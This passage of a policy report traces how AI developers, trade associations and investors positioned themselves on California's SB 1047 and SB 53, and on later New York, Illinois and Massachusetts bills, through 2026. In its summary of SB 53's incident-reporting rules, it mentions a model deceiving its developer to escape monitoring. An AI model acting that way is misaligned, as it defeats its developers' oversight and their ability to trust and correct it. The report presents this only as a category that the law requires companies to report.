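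Some secondary accounts are unreliable on OpenAI's position. The Future of Life Institute says the company argued that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but Kwon objects to neither in his letter. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes large corporations as roughly split over the bill and reportedly lists OpenAI as a supporter in a table, although Kwon put the word "OPPOSE" in the heading of his letter.

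### Anthropic's conditional support

Anthropic set out its terms on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it wanted. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic's main proposal for SB 1047 was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under the bill's existing text, the state could sue a developer for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted each developer to publish a plan but choose its contents. The state could act if the developer had no plan, lied about it or failed to follow it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe did occur and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability.

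Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy for the company and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with less experience could easily require the wrong tests.

But deterrence depends on developers taking the danger seriously. Anthropic thought its proposal should appeal to sceptics, who could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. The public would share that peril, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

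Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The table compares the main amendments with Anthropic's requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its most important duties | Mostly met |
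| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Mostly met |
| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Added | Met |
| Have developers publish redacted safety plans | Added | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Met |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed | Met |
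| Cover modified models only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | A fixed threshold of $10 million | Partly met |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Deadline still too short for Anthropic | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Lighter duties for contractors, but broad protections kept | Mostly not met |

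Wiener said he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he acknowledged that the amendments did not meet every request. The Los Angeles Times (2024) also reported that he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account.

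The table is weaker evidence of influence than this, because several groups had asked for the same changes. Calvin, for example, credits start-ups and larger companies with the removal of the pricing rules. At least one amendment went against Anthropic's general approach by having the state issue binding regulations for auditors instead of only guidance.

Some campaigners thought Wiener had conceded too much. The consumer group Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had left the committee with less "teeth".

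On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom. He described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was "not certain of this" (Anthropic (2024)). He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the resistance, saying they had paid too little attention to avoidable burdens "until very late in the process".

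Amodei never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) nevertheless listed Anthropic among its supporters, as did many other accounts. "Cautious support" fairly describes Anthropic's position, but that support was weaker than OpenAI's opposition.

Elon Musk was less equivocal, saying in the last week of August that California should pass the bill, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. Musk ran xAI, so the heads of two frontier developers now favoured the bill to some degree, although Musk gave his support in a post on X rather than in a formal company letter. The employees' letter urging Newsom to sign followed in September.

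### The vote and the veto

According to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August. The Senate then approved the amended text. The Assembly would have needed 54 votes to override a veto, so opponents could still defeat the bill by persuading the governor to veto it.

Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work.

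The California Chamber of Commerce followed on 6 September with a request from a coalition that included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association. The coalition dismissed the amendments as changes "at the edges" but offered to support "something similar" the following year, through an executive order or another bill, perhaps one based on federal safety standards.

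Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He said it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

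Newsom's first objection resembled the California Chamber's complaint that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. But he rejected OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and he disagreed with the view that the state had no role in matters of national security.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message, such as Pelosi's opposition or a fear that companies would leave. His later decision to sign SB 53 also casts some doubt on the reason he emphasised most, that SB 1047 could miss small but dangerous models. SB 53 is no better at catching them, because it uses the same computing threshold and applies its strictest duties only to developers with large revenues.

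### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

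Smaller frontier developers publish only basic information about each model, such as its intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

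The law does not specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

An earlier version was stricter. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved it. The main changes were these:

- They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
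- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They replaced the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They made risk assessments for models used only inside a company confidential, with summaries going to the state.
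- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The loss of audits probably matters most for enforcement. An auditor might have discovered that a company was not following its framework. Without audits, the state must rely more on company disclosures, incident reports and whistleblowers. The contractors who lost protection include outside testers, who may be among the first to notice a problem.

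### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

SB 53 was last amended on 5 September 2025, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three days later. Anthropic said the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort, SB 1047. This criticism of SB 1047 was harsher than Amodei's assessment of it in August 2024.

SB 53 includes several changes that companies had sought in SB 1047 but didn't get. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, cloud companies don't have to investigate their customers, the whistleblower protections exclude contractors, and no agency decides what belongs in a safety plan.

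SB 53 lacks what Anthropic described in July 2024 as "the core of the proposal", which was liability for a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval, and he wanted "harder incentives" as well. SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own promises but imposes no new liability for harm. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it suggested improvements to the computing threshold, the detail in disclosures and regulators' ability to update the rules, but did not ask for liability.

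Anthropic may have decided that a liability bill could not pass or become less interested in one, but the files don't show which. The company said SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, so compliance would take little effort and we can infer little about its motives from the endorsement. It also said the law would prevent companies from cutting back their disclosures to compete.

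### The other companies and the trade associations

No other frontier developer appears among the bill's registered supporters. OpenAI took no public position on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute, but in an August 2025 letter to Newsom it warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and urged California to align its requirements with federal and international ones. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2024, when it openly opposed SB 1047.

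Meta changed more, from openly fighting SB 1047 to taking no public position on SB 53. xAI also took no public position on SB 53, despite Musk's earlier support for SB 1047. For Google, the Future of Life Institute cites only the opposition of TechNet, an association that represents the company, and this is weak evidence of Google's own view.

The associations differed in how firmly they objected. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the final changes.

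The three associations' joint letter shows how much the dispute had narrowed. They acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to the bill and asked for changes that included better protection for trade secrets, 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, and coverage of powerful models from small developers. The last request was awkward because the California Chamber had warned in 2024 about harm to start-ups. Granting it would also have given more companies a reason to oppose the bill.

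In September 2024, the California Chamber offered to support a similar measure the next year. A year later it was still asking for amendments, but it had moved from outright to conditional opposition.

### A rough natural experiment

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and reached the same governor a year apart, which makes them look like an experiment on the effect of a split within the industry.

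| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Required | Removed |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsement |
| OpenAI | Opposition | No position on the bill, but a plea against separate state rules |
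| Google | Opposition | Opposition from an association that represents it |
| Meta | Opposition | No public position |
| xAI | Support from Musk | No public position |
| Outcome | Veto | Law |

Public splits among AI companies were not enough to get SB 1047 enacted. In 2024 companies and their leaders argued openly for and against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 only one frontier developer took a clear public position on SB 53, and Newsom signed it. The main change in the industry between the two bills was that opposition became quieter, while support did not spread to more frontier developers.

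Almost everything changed between SB 1047 and SB 53, not just whether the companies were split, so we can't conclude from this that a split is useless or that quiet opposition is enough for success.

SB 53's milder content is probably the most important difference. The bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the customer checks and the liability for harm, three of the provisions the California Chamber had attacked most fiercely. Companies had less reason to fight it, and Newsom had less reason to fear they would leave. The milder content can therefore explain both the muted opposition and Newsom's signature, even if the split among companies had no effect.

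After the veto, Newsom also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. In 2024 he could have found eminent scientists to support either decision on SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office often pointed out, while Li opposed it. Her role in the working group made it harder to dismiss the group's June 2025 report as the work of people who had always wanted regulation.

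The report did not endorse a particular bill, and SB 53 did not follow all its advice. The group warned against using characteristics such as size to decide which companies to cover, yet SB 53 uses revenue. It also emphasised independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits from the bill. The report may have helped Newsom mainly politically, since he could present SB 53 as the product of a process he had started.

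Federal politics had also changed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to one to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 might have been pointless. But no moratorium was in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 either, so the Senate vote doesn't by itself explain why he signed SB 53. President Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke Biden's executive order on AI may have mattered more, because OpenAI and the California Chamber had both cited that order as evidence that the federal government was already acting.

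### Whether the split gave leverage

Given the veto, the split gave supporters of SB 1047 no leverage over the final decision. It probably had little effect on the earlier votes either, because the Senate and two Assembly committees had approved the bill by large margins before Anthropic offered its conditional support.

The split changed the bill's text, mainly to Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic promised support in return for changes and got a narrower bill, and Wiener publicly acknowledged the company's influence. He may have hoped that the concessions would isolate the remaining opponents, but OpenAI came out against the bill less than a week after he announced them, and the trade associations insisted that the amendments had changed nothing important.

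SB 53 meets more of the test, since it became law. Supporters also had Anthropic's endorsement, which the committee's analysis quotes at length as the argument in favour. But the bill probably would not have failed without the endorsement. The committee had already approved the stricter version by ten votes to none. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, although that vote is weaker evidence because Wiener had not yet added the transparency rules. If the endorsement was decisive, it was with Newsom, and no public document shows that it changed his mind.

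The people involved gave more credit to other causes. When SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office said it would put the working group's recommendations into law. The office's press release quoted researchers, campaigners and the heads of smaller companies, but nobody from Anthropic. The trade associations said amendments had improved the bill. Anthropic also cited the working group, along with the lessons of SB 1047.

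These statements are not neutral, because Wiener had good reason to flatter a governor whose signature he needed and to avoid presenting the bill as one company's project. Anthropic's support may have helped Newsom answer the charge that the law would drive AI companies away. He might have hesitated if Anthropic had joined OpenAI in asking him to leave the matter to the federal government, but this is a guess, and he already had a milder bill and a report from his own experts.

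The legislature may act again after SB 53. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers, though only the legislature can make the changes. Anthropic has also suggested when it might accept more regulation. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", or between August 2026 and August 2027.

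## Financial and lobbying records: investors in AI and the restraint bills

Legislative files record what companies wanted, but their investors may want something else. The evidence about investors comes from their public campaigns, ownership records, lobbying reports and the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. False statements in lobbying reports and prospectuses carry legal penalties, so the figures in them are fairly reliable. These documents are less informative about motives, because lobbyists don't have to report which side they took and lawyers write a prospectus partly to prevent lawsuits.

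### The venture capital campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, were among the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. In June 2024, Y Combinator and more than 100 start-ups signed a letter protesting the bill. According to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter soon afterwards, arguing that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses.

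Supporters replied that very few start-ups could afford to train a model above the bill's $100 million threshold. But many start-ups build products on models that a larger company has released for anyone to download. The threshold would not protect them if Meta stopped releasing its models for fear of liability, because they would then have to pay for access to another company's model or use a weaker one. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might also train models large enough for the bill to cover.

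The danger to open models depended on how much liability the bill created. Wiener accused both investors of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". He insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This was too reassuring, because the bill let the state sue before any harm occurred, and Wiener did not limit that power until August.

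Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported the bill, predicted that venture capitalists would oppose it "irrespective of its content". SB 53, a much milder bill, partly tested this prediction a year later, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected. In September 2025 its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, and its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, argued that many state AI bills might violate the constitutional limits on interfering with interstate commerce. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, who ran the firm's government affairs, said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but complained that it regulated how companies develop AI and could entrench the largest ones.

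Hendrycks was therefore partly right. The concessions in SB 53 seem to have softened the firm's criticism but did not win its support. The firm now objected mainly to states regulating AI development at all, and a milder state bill could not resolve that objection.

### Investors who disagreed

Investors who supported either bill are harder to name. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator who now funds AI safety start-ups, praised SB 53 in July 2025 as a well-designed example of state leadership. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Organisations that he funds supported SB 1047. Neither man spoke for a fund as large as Andreessen Horowitz. Their views show some disagreement among investors, but not an even split.

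Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about SB 1047 with Elon Musk, who controlled xAI. The firm bought shares in xAI in May 2024, and three months later Musk called for the bill to pass. His position shows that a minority investor cannot necessarily stop a founder from supporting a restraint. The firm had also invested in OpenAI and in Mistral, a French developer of open models, so its financial interests extended beyond small start-ups.

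Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic have since financed rival groups in election campaigns.

### Who owns and supplies Anthropic

Anthropic and Google would be counted on opposite sides of SB 1047, although Google owns part of Anthropic. Amazon also owns a stake. At the price of Anthropic's share offering, each of the two stakes was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

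Amazon and Google also belong to TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which both opposed SB 1047 and, less firmly, SB 53. The two companies were therefore helping to pay for opposition to a bill endorsed by a company they partly owned. This does not prove that either company asked for that opposition.

Anthropic's suppliers have several interests in the company. The table combines the ownership details with the computing commitments reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

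| Company | Interest in Anthropic's shares | Anthropic's computing commitments to it | Interest in a competing developer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Amazon | Stake worth over $100 billion | $110 billion | Trains its own models |
| Google | Stake worth over $100 billion | $114.5 billion | Trains its own models |
| Microsoft | Bought shares alongside the public offering | $44.9 billion | Large investor in OpenAI, and trains its own models |

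Anthropic has also committed $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which develops the rival Grok models. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares alongside Microsoft.

Cross-ownership can give a company less reason to fight a rule. Suppose a disclosure law would cost Google $100 million but raise Anthropic's value by $1 billion, because customers would trust Anthropic more. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, it would break even. But if a law halted training, Google would lose money on its own models, on its shares in Anthropic and perhaps on sales of computing power. Cross-ownership could therefore unite the two companies against a strict rule, even if it makes them less divided over a mild one.

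Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to dictate Anthropic's position, because they hold a special class without general voting rights. But they may have other influence. Godoy's *Democratic US senators question Google and Microsofts AI deals* describes a Federal Trade Commission staff report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In at least one partnership, the AI developer gave its cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. At least one contract prevented a developer from launching a model without also releasing it through the provider. The staff withheld details about individual companies, so we don't know which of these terms applied to Anthropic.

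### What lobbying reports leave out

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. They do not have to divide the total among those subjects or say whether they wanted a bill to pass.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta also lobbies on matters such as privacy and children's safety, so this figure doesn't show how much it spent on lobbying about AI.

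Companies with opposite aims can raise the same subject, even a narrower one. Gold reports that AI companies were also discussing antitrust law. A company might want permission to agree on a slowdown with its competitors, which a court could otherwise treat as collusion, or it might want to discourage regulators from investigating its partnerships with cloud providers.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. It was promoting its own draft federal bill, but it had also spent at least $90,000 over a year lobbying for data-centre development in California, which would help it train and sell more models. Its rising spending is therefore not evidence that it had turned against regulation, but we cannot count all of it as support for restraint either.

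### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Days later it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if competitors worldwide agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic published the prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company would let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but would still slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

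Anthropic's prospectus had 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned in them that an accident at any developer could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind about regulation, because a company can support some rules and fear others, and lawyers list almost every foreseeable harm in risk factors.

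Anthropic also gave investors a less routine warning that its political positions could be expensive. Officials might single it out for investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in public contracts and visa decisions, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). The company had some reason to worry, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain offensive military uses of its models, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. Shareholders who took the warning seriously might prefer Anthropic to say less about regulation, even if they did not object to the rules it supported.

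Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public-benefit purpose, even if that reduced the near-term value of their shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The law lets them put safety ahead of profit in a particular case but doesn't specify when they should.

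### The founders' control

Shareholders who want Anthropic to drop its support for restraint cannot outvote its seven founders. The founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares the company sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects could. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it works as an AI safety body.

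These arrangements protect the founders from other shareholders but not from their own financial interests. Each founder held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, according to a table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would still leave each with around $4 billion.

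Founder control can also shut out shareholders who want more restraint. Meta's founder controls most of its votes, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. In October the New York City comptroller, Mark Levine, who manages the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its public offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety and the pace of development. But he had little leverage, because only $7 million of the funds' more than $325 billion was invested in Anthropic, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

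### Senator Warren's questions

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent Dario Amodei ten questions in late October and asked for answers by 3 November. She asked about Anthropic's ties to partners such as Amazon and Broadcom and how it could justify a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). She also objected that stock index companies had dropped their waiting periods for new listings. Funds that track their indexes would soon have to buy Anthropic's shares with people's retirement savings, whatever the price.

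Warren argued that so much public money would probably speed up development of a technology that Anthropic itself called potentially catastrophic. She said regulators should examine the risks first. The day before trading began, she accused Anthropic of failing "to answer for the potential threats" to retirement savings and the financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. She called on Congress to pass safeguards quickly.

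If index funds do buy the shares, strict restraints could become harder to pass, because legislators would know that a law stopping companies from training new models would reduce the value of millions of retirement accounts. This influence resembles the structural power that Hacker and Pierson describe, since it would not depend on lobbying. Anthropic's founders could sincerely support a halt and still have made one politically harder by selling shares.

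### Will shareholders pull dissenters back?

Shareholders without enough votes can still put pressure on a company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors had no legal power to reverse OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but Microsoft and venture capitalists joined the staff in pressing for his return. Anthropic's general counsel assured its investors that the same thing could not happen there. Even a founder who controls the votes needs employees to stay, and many of them now own shares that they can sell or soon will be able to.

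By November, Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year if revenue stopped growing. A long pause in releasing new models could therefore leave it with large fixed bills and falling sales. This risk is less urgent because the offering raised $81.3 billion from public investors and Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

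Some critics think commercial pressure has already changed Anthropic. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the company raised $30 billion the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and had weakened earlier versions of its safety policy as its value rose. The timing does not show that investors asked for the changes. Anthropic's value was rising almost continuously, so any change would have come at a higher valuation, and competition from other developers could also explain the decision. Before the listing, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics made a similar complaint in a statement, which UA.News described in *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that favoured it.

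On a more hopeful reading, shareholders have a financial reason to keep Anthropic cautious, because safety is part of what it sells. Most of its customers are businesses, and a bank may pay more for a model that is less likely to leak its data or damage its systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and results. Critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing" also assume that its warnings help it commercially.

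In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because the company had to consider the public benefit. The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price. Investors may have decided that safety would be profitable, or they may have expected Anthropic never to make an expensive sacrifice for it.

The two readings differ most over mild rules. If safety attracts customers, shareholders should be happy for Anthropic to support disclosure and outside testing, especially if competitors have to pay for them too. If shareholders care mainly about growth or avoiding political trouble, they may want the company to stay out of such debates. Under either reading, shareholders have little reason to support a halt, because a reputation for safety is worth less to a company that cannot sell new models.

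On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic has not been public long enough to test that promise. Most of its earlier shareholders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year. OpenAI, its closest rival, expects to go public in 2027.

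## Positions over time: the same AI companies on later bills, 2025 to December 2026

SB 53 required large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Legislators elsewhere soon proposed further measures, including yearly audits, outside evaluations every four months and federal authority to stop dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had several chances to confirm or abandon the positions they had taken in California.

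Following one company from bill to bill has an advantage over comparing different companies, because the company's leaders and business stay much the same. But the bills, the company's finances and national politics often changed at the same time, so it can be hard to know which of them changed its position.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was stricter than SB 53. This version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic took no formal position. Jack Clark, a co-founder, thought the bill was too broad and its fines could endanger smaller companies.

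Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it, while asking Congress for a federal law.

OpenAI had done much the same in California. After SB 53 became law, the company praised the state for creating "a critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government, as quoted by California congresswoman Matsui (2025). Praise given after a bill becomes law may show only that the company has accepted the result, as employers did with Social Security.

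### Liability and audits in Illinois

In the spring of 2026, Illinois considered two AI safety bills that divided the companies differently. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it.

Anthropic's opposition is informative because the company would have received the same protection as OpenAI. The opposition was also consistent with its 2024 argument that developers should share the blame for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it.

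Both companies testified in favour of the other bill, SB 315, which the Illinois Senate passed by 52 votes to five in May, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The bill resembled the California and New York laws but also required independent audits for developers with revenue above $500 million. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

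This was a large change for OpenAI. In 2024 it had objected to California regulating frontier models at all, and now it supported a state law with the kind of audit requirement that California had removed from SB 53. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted other states to pass similar laws, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Since states were going to regulate anyway, OpenAI had reason to prefer one modest set of rules to many different ones, which is close to what Meckling calls hedging.

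The law also required few changes from the companies that endorsed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, said the law's requirements mirrored what leading developers already did voluntarily, but would set a baseline for all of them.

Opposition came mainly from associations. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which counts Google among its members, complained that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. But such a start-up would rarely have $500 million in revenue, so his objection made more sense as a warning about where the rules might lead.

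OpenAI and Anthropic also both backed two California bills on outside assessment. SB 813 would have given state-approved private organisations a role in checking AI developers, and AB 1405 concerned a register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. By this point the two companies agreed that outsiders should check a developer's work, but they had not yet had to agree on how much those outsiders could examine.

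### The Massachusetts evaluator bill

That disagreement came in Massachusetts, where the state Senate passed an economic development bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). The bill would require leading AI developers to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the findings would be public, but that the state could not use them to halt development.

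The annual Illinois audits mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety rules, so a developer with undemanding rules could pass easily. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge how dangerous the model was, regardless of the developer's rules.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the Illinois version. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

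Fowler's warning has some merit, because delaying a model that finds software flaws would also delay the people trying to repair them. But the bill gives the state no power to hold a model back, so any delay would come from preparing for a review. The amount of preparation would depend on details that evaluators and developers have not tried in practice.

Google was also on the other side from Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

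The split has not yet affected a final decision. The House and Governor Maura Healey would have to accept the Senate's provisions, which Healey left out of her original proposal. Around the start of November, the result still depended on negotiations between the two chambers, Boston 25 News reported. Legislators have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026).

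### Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

A company can support a strict state law and still hope that Congress will "preempt" it, or override it with a federal law. Technology companies had repeatedly sought preemption since the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Late that year, House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

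On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to bypass Congress. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

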